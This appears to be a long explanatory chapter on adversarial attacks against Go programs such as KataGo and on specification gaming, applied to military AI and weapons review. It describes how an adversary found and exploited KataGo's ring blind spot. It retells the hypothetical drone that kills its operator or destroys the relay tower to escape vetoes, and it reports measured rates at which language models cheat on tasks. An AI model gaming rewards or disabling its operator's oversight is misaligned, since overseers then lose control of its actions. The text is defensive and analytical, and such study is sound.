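Wang and colleagues could run KataGo's neural network on any position and read its output, but they did not use the network's weights. KataGo also did not change while they trained their program against it. Anyone who downloads a copy of KataGo has at least this much access.

Their adversary started with a random network and played against KataGo instead of against itself. It learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then later ones, and finally the latest version with more and more search.

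Training the first adversary took 20 days of computing on one V100, a data-center graphics processor, or 0.13 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary got KataGo to pass too early. After KataGo's last move, its network predicted on average that it would win by about 134 points, when it was about to lose by 86. When the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too soon, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

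They repeated the training against the corrected program and found a more serious weakness. Training the second adversary took 2,223 processor-days, or about five weeks on 64 processors. Wang and colleagues estimated that this was 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo, and a later estimate was 10 percent. The table shows how often this adversary beat KataGo without the passing rule. Search is measured in visits, and each visit is one pass through a tree of imagined futures like MuZero's.

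| KataGo's visits per move | Test games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at about 128 visits per move. At 10 million visits, each move takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer. The last row is based on only 50 games, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 58 to 84 percent.

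More search helps KataGo. The researchers went back to the last winnable position in ten games it had lost, and in eight of them 500,000 visits were enough to find a winning move. But the adversary had also trained against deeper search, and it learned to set longer traps. When KataGo searched with 10 million visits, its fatal mistake came an average of 8.4 moves before it was punished, compared with 6.4 for an earlier adversary facing much less search. In five positions from games lost at a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

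The adversary plays Go badly. Wang and colleagues put it on a public server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and reached the rank of a novice.

### The ring that KataGo fails to defend

Go players take turns placing stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19 by 19, and don't move them afterward. Neighboring stones of one color form a group. When the opponent fills the last empty point next to a group, the whole group comes off the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

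The adversary begins by placing a small group that looks lost. KataGo surrounds it with a closed ring of stones. The adversary then slowly encloses the ring from outside, trapping it between the adversary's inner and outer stones. KataGo could still save the ring easily, for instance by capturing the small group in the middle, which would open up empty points. Instead it plays elsewhere until the adversary captures the entire ring, a loss large enough to decide the game.

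In one game that Wang and colleagues analyze, the adversary began its encirclement at move 74, and KataGo could have escaped until move 189. Someone who had played Go for a few months might have found a saving move. For most of such a game, KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the estimate can stay high for many moves after the position has become hopeless.

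People can learn the pattern too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was the strongest program on a public server. Pelrine even won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically any opponent.

Ordinary good play is much less effective than these tricks. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat a newer KataGo by two games to one, but he received a two-stone head start. He won the deciding game by avoiding fights and securing territory, according to Ifeng's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), which cites the news agency Yonhap.

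Other superhuman Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat these programs. People using the ring by hand have also beaten both programs, as well as two others, FineArt and Sai.

### Why self-play allows this

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors policy plays rock 40 percent of the time and paper and scissors 30 percent each, scoring +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Against an opponent who chooses at random, the policy breaks even on average. Against someone who always plays paper, it wins with scissors 30 percent of the time and loses with rock 40 percent of the time, so it loses an average of 0.1 points per round. Training against the random opponent would never correct this, because every policy breaks even on average against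 that opponent.

The general distinction is between a policy's average score against the opponents it meets and its score against the worst possible opponent:

$$J_{\text{avg}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim D}\left[v(\pi, o)\right], \qquad J_{\text{worst}}(\pi) = \min_{o}\, v(\pi, o)$$

Here v(π, o) is the expected score of policy π against opponent o, and D is the mix of opponents in training. The example policy averages 0 and has a worst case of −0.1. Only the rules of the game limit how far apart the average and the worst case can be.

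Novices beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, forming a cycle like rock-paper-scissors. Some researchers had expected such cycles to fade in games like Go as players improve. In theory, self-play should also close the gap the adversary exploits, because idealized versions of it settle on a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

In self-play, an agent's opponent is a copy with the same blind spots. If both sides wrongly consider a ring safe, neither has a reason to attack it, so the mistake rarely loses a game and training rarely corrects it. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explains that self-play explores ordinary fights between large groups fairly well but seldom produces rings. The network does not apply enough of what it learned from those fights to rings.

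A rare mistake also has almost no effect on the average win rate. Suppose an agent wins 95 percent of ordinary games but loses every game that contains a ring, so an opponent who can always produce a ring would always beat it. If one training game in 10,000 contains a ring, the agent's overall win rate is 94.99 percent. Fixing the weakness would raise that by about a hundredth of a percentage point, too little to notice in a few thousand test games.

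A neural network can learn to judge these situations if its training includes them. In the games with the passing trick, the adversary's network, much smaller than KataGo's, predicted the final score almost exactly. Leagues like those used to train AlphaStar and Heron's dogfighting agent provide a wider mix of opponents, and Wang and colleagues consider them promising, though they require more computation. But a league contains only the opponents that its training produces, so a weakness that no member has learned to exploit can remain.

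### Three defenses and what got through

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from hand-written ring positions. This worked against the existing adversary, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network using only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary for another 1,155 processor-days. It still used a ring, in a slightly different form, and won 47 percent of games against the same network at 4,096 visits per move.

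Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) went on to test three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was much longer practice on ring positions, which they tested by attacking KataGo networks from December 2023 and May 2024. For the second, they put a KataGo network through nine rounds of attack and defense. In each round, the network trained until it could beat the latest adversary, and the adversary then trained against the improved network. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer. A convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighborhoods, so it might have had trouble recognizing a large ring, while a transformer can relate distant points directly.

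| Defense | Result against the original adversary | Newly trained adversary's win rate | Adversary's computing as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Lost 97% at 4,096 visits | – | 10% |
| Practice on ring positions (May 2024 network) | Defended well | 56% at 65,536 visits | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Defended well | 42% at 65,536 visits | 26% |
| Transformer network | Lost 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits | 467% |

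The computing shares include training the adversary that each attack started from. This explains the last row, where most of the computing went into the original adversary. The extra training took less computing than training the transformer did. The transformer was much weaker than KataGo, reaching only the level of top human players, so the attack on it is the least informative of the three tests.

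Most of the new attacks were again rings, with a different size, shape or group in the middle. People find the variations about equally easy to handle, but networks that had learned to defend against one often failed against another. Tseng and colleagues also found one attack that used no ring. It led KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions stopped it from taking stones back. The attack won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, though it worked less well against deeper search. KataGo's developer thinks the network never learned that the rule mattered there, because the rule almost never matters in such positions.

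The defenses did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, an adversary trained from an early version of the original won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096. However, the defended network had also become weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66 percent of its games against the KataGo network it had started from when both used 4,096 visits.

In the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to stop them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing. They also conclude that training against a large enough collection of attacks might protect a program fully, but nobody knows how large it would have to be.

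Later results leave the question open. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers and cut the success rate of an existing ring attack from 70 to 24 percent. But it left new attacks to future work, and earlier defenses had also done well until someone trained an adversary against them. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) used newly trained attackers in a much smaller game, and agents that had practiced against adversaries kept high scores. That is encouraging for the general approach, but a small game has far fewer situations to cover than Go.

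KataGo's training site announced very strong new networks in March and April 2026, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* describes a later transformer-based release that misreads complicated fights less often. No attack tests on the 2026 networks appear to be public. Tseng and colleagues' experiment suggests that a transformer alone will not remove the weakness.

### From Go to weapons

A similar attack on a weapon would require four conditions. The enemy must observe or capture the system, and must practice against it or a close copy. Its forces must then be able to carry out the moves they discover, and the system must stay unchanged long enough for them to do so. All four conditions held for KataGo from the start. None of these experiments involved an aircraft or a drone, so whether such an attack would work on a weapon depends on how well each condition would hold in war.

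Armed forces keep their software secret, so an enemy can't simply download a fighter's policy. But drones crash in enemy territory, and if one's memory survives, the enemy could recover the network itself, which is more than Wang and colleagues used. Encryption or automatic erasure may prevent this. An attack might also work without access to the exact system. The adversary trained against KataGo won some games against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, although its win rate fell from over 97 percent to 6 percent or less. But those programs learned the same game by almost the same method as KataGo, while two countries' combat agents may have little in common.

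Wang and colleagues could play as many games as their computing budget allowed, under the exact rules of the real game. An enemy with a captured policy would have to connect it to a simulator of the weapon's sensors and movement, and would then face a sim-to-real gap of its own. Small errors in predicting the target's behavior can matter a great deal. Against KataGo with eight visits per move, the passing trick won 88 percent of games when the adversary accounted for KataGo's search in predicting its replies, and 15 percent when it assumed that KataGo did not search. An enemy who can only watch the weapon in combat would learn more slowly still. Pelrine learned the ring from game records, but those games were played by an adversary that had already found it.

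An attack that depends on an exact sequence of moves would probably fail in the air because, unlike a Go move, a pilot's turn can't be repeated exactly as it worked in the simulator, and wind, sensor noise and other aircraft change the situation further. But the ring used against Go programs is a general pattern that people can produce in many ways. *Adversarial Policies* also found that victims were easier to attack when their observations contained more numbers. If that is true of aircraft, an enemy could have more to exploit when dogfighting agents receive raw sensor data instead of the short, clean description of the opponent they have been given.

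The enemy's crews also have to be willing to try such a trick. The ring attack gives up most of the board at first, and when it fails, the adversary usually loses badly. Losing badly does no harm in Go, but a pilot who would win half of all fights by ordinary means has no reason to risk a trick that works 47 percent of the time. The trick would be attractive against an agent that otherwise always wins, or if the bait is a cheap drone.

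Updating software can stop an attack, but frequent updates have not made KataGo safe from the ring attack. Its volunteers have uploaded 944 networks since November 2020, about one every two days, and new versions of the attack still beat the network of May 2024. Updates meant to improve general strength did not remove the weakness, and those aimed at the weakness stopped only the known versions of the attack. The targeted updates did force attackers to train again, which gives the defender time. In a military system, that time helps only if the armed forces notice the attack and can test and approve a correction before the enemy finds the next variation.

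Human supervision is a reason to doubt the whole argument, since an amateur watching KataGo could have stepped in at any point during the hundred or so moves of the encirclement. Supervisors of a radar schedule or a battle plan may have as much time, but a safety pilot in a head-on pass has about a second, and a drone that has lost its radio link has no supervisor. Supervisors also have to assess the situation themselves, because KataGo's own estimate showed a 99 percent chance of winning until it was too late.

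The attack needs all four conditions, so it is less likely than any one of them. If each had a 70 percent chance of holding, given the ones before it, all four would hold only 24 percent of the time. The 70 percent figure is invented, and the real chances surely differ between weapons. A few crewed jets with secret, closely watched software are a poor target. Large numbers of identical drones in a long war are a much better one, because the enemy will recover some of them and can experiment on them. The drones also share the same policy, so a trick that beats one should beat the others until an update arrives, whereas a thousand human pilots would not all make the same mistake.

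The drones' owner can look for such tricks first, with full access to the policy and the original simulator. This is more thorough than waiting for users to notice them. Enthusiasts and professionals had played and studied with KataGo for about three years without, as far as Wang and colleagues know, anyone exploiting the ring. The computing needed for the search is also falling. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that doesn't need to train an adversary to look for situations in which an agent fails. If a search finds nothing, the policy may still have weaknesses that another method or more computing would reveal.

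## When the reward is not the mission: the "rogue drone" story and documented cases

A military mission, unlike a win at Go, is hard to write as a formula, which leaves more room for specification gaming. The best-known military example is a 2023 story about a simulated drone that attacked its operator, but the Air Force and the officer who told the story say nobody ran that simulation. Researchers have documented many real cases of the same kind in games and simulators.

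### What Colonel Hamilton said

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the U.S. Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The society's report, Robinson and Bridgewater's *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (2023), says he cautioned against relying too much on AI, which is easy to deceive and comes up with highly unexpected strategies.

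Hamilton then described a simulated test. A drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator gave the final "go" or "no-go". The drone earned points for destroying sites, so it missed out on points whenever the operator said "no-go". "It killed the operator because that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective," Hamilton said. The trainers then took points away for killing the operator, so the drone instead destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

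The story spread quickly, and on June 2 the society added a correction. As Reuters reported in *Simulation of AI drone killing its human operator was hypothetical* (2023), Hamilton said he had misspoken and that the simulation was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he told the society, adding that nobody would need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. An Air Force spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, also denied that the service had run any such simulation. In Air Force Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023), she suggested that people had taken Hamilton's remarks out of context.

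The society quoted Hamilton as saying "We were training it in simulation", which sounds like a description of a real test, so "misspoke" fits better than "out of context". The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was...* pointed out that headquarters might not know about an obscure virtual test at Eglin Air Force Base, where Hamilton worked. But Hamilton denied that such a test took place, and Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023) found no evidence that it had. Full Fact did not learn who outside the military had come up with the thought experiment.

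### What the story takes for granted

The rogue drone story is a thought experiment that nobody has run, but it can still be instructive if its premises hold. It assumes that the reward counts every destroyed site, including those the operator wanted to spare. That mistake is realistic, since the Army's agents in StarCraft II earned 10 points for each enemy unit they destroyed, and the score did not depend on anyone's approval. It is also easy to correct by giving points only for sites the operator has approved. The agent then gains nothing from destroying a vetoed site and loses future points if it silences the operator. But it still gains from each approval, so an agent that chooses which pictures to send the operator might learn to pick those that make a doubtful target look certain.

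For the story to happen, the drone also has to be able to fire at the operator or the tower. If the simulator represents the operator only as a stream of yes-or-no messages, the drone has no person to target. If the simulator includes friendly people and buildings, software can block weapon releases at their coordinates, much as AlphaZero's designers gave illegal moves a probability of zero. The War Zone asked why the programmers in the story had deducted points for attacking friendly forces instead of blocking such attacks.

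The simulator must then include code that stops the "no-go" messages when the tower falls. In the Army's StarCraft scenario, every order arrived intact, so destroying a tower would have changed nothing. But armed forces want simulators that include radio links, because jamming matters in war. This failure therefore becomes more likely as simulators improve, unlike most failures of simulator-trained agents, which become less likely.

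Finally, the agent has to destroy the tower at least a few times during training and score higher afterward. It doesn't need to understand what the tower is for. If random early behavior destroys the tower in one mission out of 10,000, a million simulated missions will include about a hundred examples. This premise is therefore realistic for a long training run, although the agent could still fail to learn the connection if vetoes are rare.

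The story also depends on what the weapon does when no message arrives. In an example with ten missile sites, the operator would veto strikes on three, and the agent earns one point for each site it destroys. The table shows the agent's score under three designs.

| When the weapon can fire | Agent obeys the operator | Agent ignores vetoes | Agent destroys the tower first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whenever the agent chooses | 7 | 10 | 10 |
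| Unless a "no-go" arrives | 7 | Impossible | 10 |
| Only after a "go" arrives | 7 | Impossible | 0 |

If the weapon can fire whenever the agent chooses, the agent has no reason to attack the tower, because ignoring the operator earns as many points and saves a missile. If the weapon needs a "go" from the operator, the agent can't score without the tower. Attacking the tower helps only if the weapon can fire unless it receives a "no". Hamilton described an operator who gave the final decision and would "say yes". That sounds like a weapon that needs a "go", in which case the drone would have had an incentive to protect its operator.

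Hamilton's "plausible" is therefore fair as a warning about how people write rewards, but much less fair as a prediction of how a weapon would behave. Designers could prevent the attack by rewarding only approved strikes, blocking fire at friendly positions or requiring a "go" before firing. BBC's *US Air Force denies AI drone attacked operator in test* reported that the defense and AI experts its reporter spoke to were very skeptical even before the correction.

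### Why one penalty is not enough

The agent's response to the penalty is the most believable part of the story. Under the design that treats silence as permission, the agent gains three extra points by silencing the operator. A two-point penalty for killing the operator would still leave it one point ahead. A 100-point penalty would make killing the operator a bad choice, but the agent could still get the three points by destroying the tower, flying behind a hill where the radio doesn't work, or firing before the operator can answer.

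Designers can penalize each way of silencing the operator, but only the ways they think of, while training tries millions of combinations of actions. Requiring a "go" from the operator works better because silence then earns no reward, whatever causes it.

A penalty can also fail simply because the agent hasn't learned to avoid the penalized action. Heron's early dogfighting agents kept hitting the altitude floor even though doing so lost them the fight.

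### Boats, blocks and swimming creatures

The standard example of specification gaming comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored 20 percent more on average than human players. OpenAI's researchers had assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race.

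Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) collected about 60 such cases in *Specification gaming*. In one, a robot arm had to put a red block on top of a blue one, and the agent was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over instead of stacking it, which raised the bottom face.

Other programs have exploited errors in simulated physics. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, recalls how the computer artist Karl Sims used simulated evolution to produce swimming creatures. His simulator calculated motion by Euler's method, which treats speed and force as constant during each short time step. This worked well for ordinary motion, but evolution found ways to cheat. For a limb that swings back and forth like a weight on a spring, each step of Euler's method multiplies the energy E by a constant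 factor:

$$E_{n+1} = \left(1 + \omega^2 \Delta t^2\right) E_n$$

Here Δt is the length of the time step, and ω is 2π times the number of swings per second. With steps of a thousandth of a second, a limb that swings once a second gains about 4 percent in energy each second, which a programmer might never notice. One that swings ten times a second has about 50 times its initial energy after one second. A simulated creature that twitches fast enough can therefore swim on energy created by the simulator's numerical error.

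Krakovna and colleagues count both kinds of exploit as specification gaming, because in both the designers made a wrong assumption about the task. The fixes differ, however, because a real robot arm would also flip the block, while Sims's creatures would stop moving in real water. The rogue drone's exploit would be the same kind as the block flipping, because destroying a real tower would also cut off the operator.

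A stronger algorithm can make a faulty reward more dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues note that a stronger algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss, so the same reward can seem safe with one generation of agents and fail with the next.

### How often current models do it

Collections of anecdotes do not show how common the behavior is, since nobody counts the agents that did what their designers wanted. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) measured how common it was in 12 language models available that spring. The models played 21 text games and could open files in which the researchers had planted opportunities to cheat. For example, some files contained the solution to a puzzle, and others revealed a bug in the game's rules.

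On average, the models took such an opportunity in 17.2 percent of three-game sessions, and in 34.8 percent of those with a planted bug. Individual models averaged between 8.5 and 28.5 percent. In a separate experiment with five of the models, cheating generally became more common as the puzzles got harder. Explicitly forbidding cheating reduced it but did not end it. The count may be somewhat high, because just opening a file with the solution counted as cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found lower rates on other tasks, from zero for two of Anthropic's Claude models to 13.9 percent, so the behavior is not inevitable.

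Çağatan and Zhao tested language models on a small boat race in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026). GPT-5-mini stepped on and off one rewarded square instead of completing laps, much like the boat in CoastRunners. But a model that completed laps earned more than twice as much reward, so GPT-5-mini seems to have fallen into a poor habit rather than found a loophole. When they trained smaller models on the visible reward, the gap between that reward and a hidden measure of the intended goal widened.

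Another of their tests is closer to Hamilton's story, because it measures whether an agent resists interruption. One model scored very well, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption square for an object to collect. It walked into the square and thought it had picked the object up. A test that recorded only whether the agent let people stop it would have given a misleadingly good result.

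### One point for every second behind the enemy

Many faulty rewards start as reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to help an agent learn. Booth, Knox and colleagues explain that experts usually find these rewards by trial and error. DeMay and colleagues, the Johns Hopkins team that built the dogfight arena, warn that shaping "is prone to incentivizing behaviors that are often unintended". They add that shaping can keep an agent from finding the best policy, because the developer has already specified part of the solution.

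A dogfighting agent might earn 10 points for a kill, plus 1 point for each second it spends behind the enemy, to help it learn good positions. An immediate kill earns 10 points and ends the fight. Trailing the enemy for 60 seconds before shooting it down earns 70, so the agent learns to delay the shot. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) states more generally that bonuses repeated at every step can favor longer episodes or delayed endings.

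In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for better positions. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor. The agent earns points for reaching a good position and loses them again when it leaves. Over a whole fight of T steps, almost everything cancels:

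$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero at the end of every fight, the extra reward adds up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the fight started. This lowers every policy's score by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. According to Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, potential-based shaping is the only form of shaping that guarantees this without assumptions about the task.

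In the dogfight, let Φ be 1 when the agent is behind the enemy and 0 otherwise, including at the end of the fight, and let γ be 0.99 per second. The agent gains 0.99 points for getting behind the enemy, loses 0.01 points for each second it stays there, and loses 1 point for leaving. The table shows the total discounted score for an agent that starts behind the enemy.

| What the agent does | Kill reward only | Plus 1 point per second | Plus potential-based shaping |
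|---|---|---|---|
| Kills at once | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| Trails for 60 seconds, then kills | 5.5 | 50.8 | 4.5 |
| Trails for 60 seconds, never shoots | 0.0 | 45.3 | −1.0 |

With the bonus per second, the immediate kill is the worst choice. Potential-based shaping makes every score one point lower than with the kill reward alone, so the immediate kill is the best choice again. A circling boat would gain nothing from this shaping, because returning to the same state cancels any shaping reward it collected on the way around.

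The result also holds for fights between two learning agents. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves that potential-based shaping leaves a game's Nash equilibria unchanged. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

### What the theorem cannot fix

The guarantee depends on how fights end. Training often stops a fight at a time limit, and *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that the last state may then have any potential. Suppose Φ is 20 when the agent is behind the enemy, and the designers forget to set it to zero when time runs out after 60 seconds. An agent that trails the enemy for the full time without shooting keeps 10.9 points of potential, more than the 10 points for an immediate kill.

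The theorem also describes the best possible policy, which training may not find. Müller and Kudenko tested an agent on a simple grid with the best possible potential function, which equals the true value of each state. With two of the four starting values they tried for the agent's estimates, it had not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps. The agent can also lose points for getting slightly closer to its goal. For example, if Φ rises from 50 to 50.4 and γ is 0.99, it loses about 0.1 points.

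Potential-based shaping preserves the original reward, including its mistakes. If the original reward counts an unapproved strike as a success, the shaped reward does too. Müller and Kudenko note that this kind of shaping cannot create an incentive to reach the goal if the original reward doesn't contain one.

DeMay and colleagues mostly avoided shaping by using curriculum learning, in which the agent starts with an easier task. A dogfighting agent might begin directly behind a slow target and move to a less favorable starting position each time it wins often enough. The reward can stay the same throughout, but the agent still learns only what that reward measures.

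### Rules of war as numbers

A kill is easy to score, but many of the restraints on a soldier, such as proportionality, are not. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. A designer could give the agent points for the advantage and subtract λ points for each civilian death, so that it attacks only if the expected total is positive. If a missile launcher is worth 10 points and λ is 5, the agent attacks when it expects one death and refuses when it expects three. If λ is 2, it attacks even when it expects four. No simulator can show which value of λ is right. The launcher's value also depends on the rest of the war, since destroying it matters less if the enemy is about to retreat.

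Human commanders face the same difficulty and don't always agree. Some armed forces have required a more senior officer to decide when expected civilian deaths exceed a set number. A person still decides those cases, whereas λ fixes the trade-off in advance for every case the agent will meet.

Doubt about identity is easier to put into a formula. If hitting an enemy earns G points, hitting a civilian costs L points and p is the probability that the target is an enemy, attacking pays when

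$$p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

With G = 10 and L = 90, the agent needs to be more than 90 percent sure to fire. The weak point is p, because the agent learns the probabilities of its simulator, as in the radar-time example. If 99 percent of the trucks near simulated launchers belong to the enemy, it learns to fire without checking further, and it may do the same on a road full of refugees. The law also requires soldiers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, without specifying a 90 percent threshold.

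Surrender changes a lawful target into a protected person within seconds. An agent can't learn to respect it if nobody in the simulator surrenders. If simulated enemies can surrender but only kills earn points, the agent learns to shoot before they do. Giving equal points for a surrender solves that problem, but in self-play a losing opponent would learn to fake a surrender and then attack, and the agent would in turn learn to treat surrenders as tricks.

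When to break off a fight depends on what happens afterward, but the training episode ends with the fight. A jet damaged in the fight may be needed the next day, or a ceasefire may make the target worthless. Designers can add points for surviving with fuel and little damage, but someone has to decide how much weight to give what happens after the fight.

### Constraints, human judgments and approval

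Some rules work better as limits than as prices. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent maximizes its reward J while keeping its expected number of violations C below a limit d:

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) \le d$$

A common method is to apply a penalty for each violation and raise it until the average falls below d. Designers don't have to guess the penalty's size, but the limit still applies only to an average in the simulator. If d is one violation per thousand missions, a policy that breaks the rule ten times in 10,000 missions meets the limit.

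A hard constraint outside the learned policy, such as a run-time safety monitor, applies every time. Steve Wright, an aerospace engineer at the University of the West of England, told the BBC that aircraft designers always include a second computer that can "pull the plug" on the first. Such a computer would stop a drone from firing at its own tower. But engineers can write a hard constraint only for things the aircraft can measure, and no instrument measures whether an attack is excessive. Software can enforce a no-fire zone around a hospital if the drone knows its own position, which jamming may prevent.

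People can often recognize good behavior that they cannot define, so another approach is to learn the reward from their judgments. They compare pairs of short recordings, and a neural network learns a score r that predicts their choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r(B) - r(A)}}$$

If pilots prefer recording A to recording B three times out of four, A's score should be about 1.1 higher than B's. Pilots who thought the X-62A's agent closed in too fast could have shown this by choosing recordings of calmer approaches, without writing a rule. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped its boat from going in circles.

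The agent then optimizes what the judges see. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that the human evaluator thought it had succeeded. People who judge recordings of air strikes would have a similar problem, because a strike on the wrong truck can look as precise as one on the right truck. The network also has to score situations that nobody judged, and OpenAI warned that it could give high scores there to behavior that serves no real-world goal.

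Requiring a human to approve each attack adds judgment that the reward lacks. But the operator usually decides using information from the drone's own sensors and software. An operator who has to rule on 200 targets an hour has 18 seconds for each, hardly enough to question a high-confidence identification.

Approval also depends on the radio link, so a drone that needs a "go" cannot fire while an enemy jams the signal. Allowing it to fire when it receives no signal would solve that problem, but would again reward the drone for losing contact with its operator, as in Hamilton's story.

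## How simulator-trained weapons are tested and approved

In the United States, a drone that can fire without an operator's approval usually has to pass a special review under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The directive does not ban such weapons, but three senior officials must approve one before formal development begins, and a slightly different group of three must approve it before troops receive it.

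Many simulator-trained systems never reach this review. The directive excludes unarmed aircraft, so it would not apply to ARTUµ's control of the U-2's radar. It also exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only a target or specific group of targets that an operator has selected. A pilot could therefore designate four enemy fighters and leave the fight to a learned policy, and the weapon would still count as semi-autonomous.

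Battle-planning software probably falls outside the directive as well, because it is not part of a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole kill chain (the steps from finding a target to attacking it) as a weapon system.

On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, but no new version appears to have become public by early December. Just Security, a law and policy website, calls for tighter definitions in the update because people use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably. Human Rights Watch (2023) considered the 2023 version an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks.

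Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. A department official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The text requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which need not mean that a human approves each attack. In June, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*).

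### Realistic tests, and new tests after every change

The directive's testing rules cover more weapons than its senior review does, because they also apply to semi-autonomous weapons. Each weapon must go through realistic developmental testing, in which engineers check the design, and operational testing, in which troops use it under combat-like conditions. The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but the waiver clause does not mention the testing rules.

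After the first round of operational testing, the forces must test any further change to check that it has not weakened critical safety features. The Department of Defense's directive tells testers to use automated tools such as simulation for this "whenever feasible". They must also look for new "operating states" and test each one. This approach suits conventional software, where an engineer might add a new mode for tracking ships. But retraining a neural network can change its behavior in thousands of situations without adding any mode. The directive also mentions "other relevant changes", but testers must work out how to find them.

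It also sets no maximum failure rate. Officials must reduce the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", and they decide what is acceptable for each weapon.

Britain's military safety standards require a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The developer of a simulator-trained weapon would have to explain why the simulated results should hold in real flight. The American directive lists what officials must verify but does not ask for one connected argument. Britain must also review whether each new weapon is lawful, because it has ratified the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol and conducts such reviews under its own policy.

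### What a run of clean flights can prove

Suppose a weapon fails in each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5 percent:

$$p_{95} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the true rate were above this limit, a clean run of that length would happen less than one time in 20.

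| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 21 | 13% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

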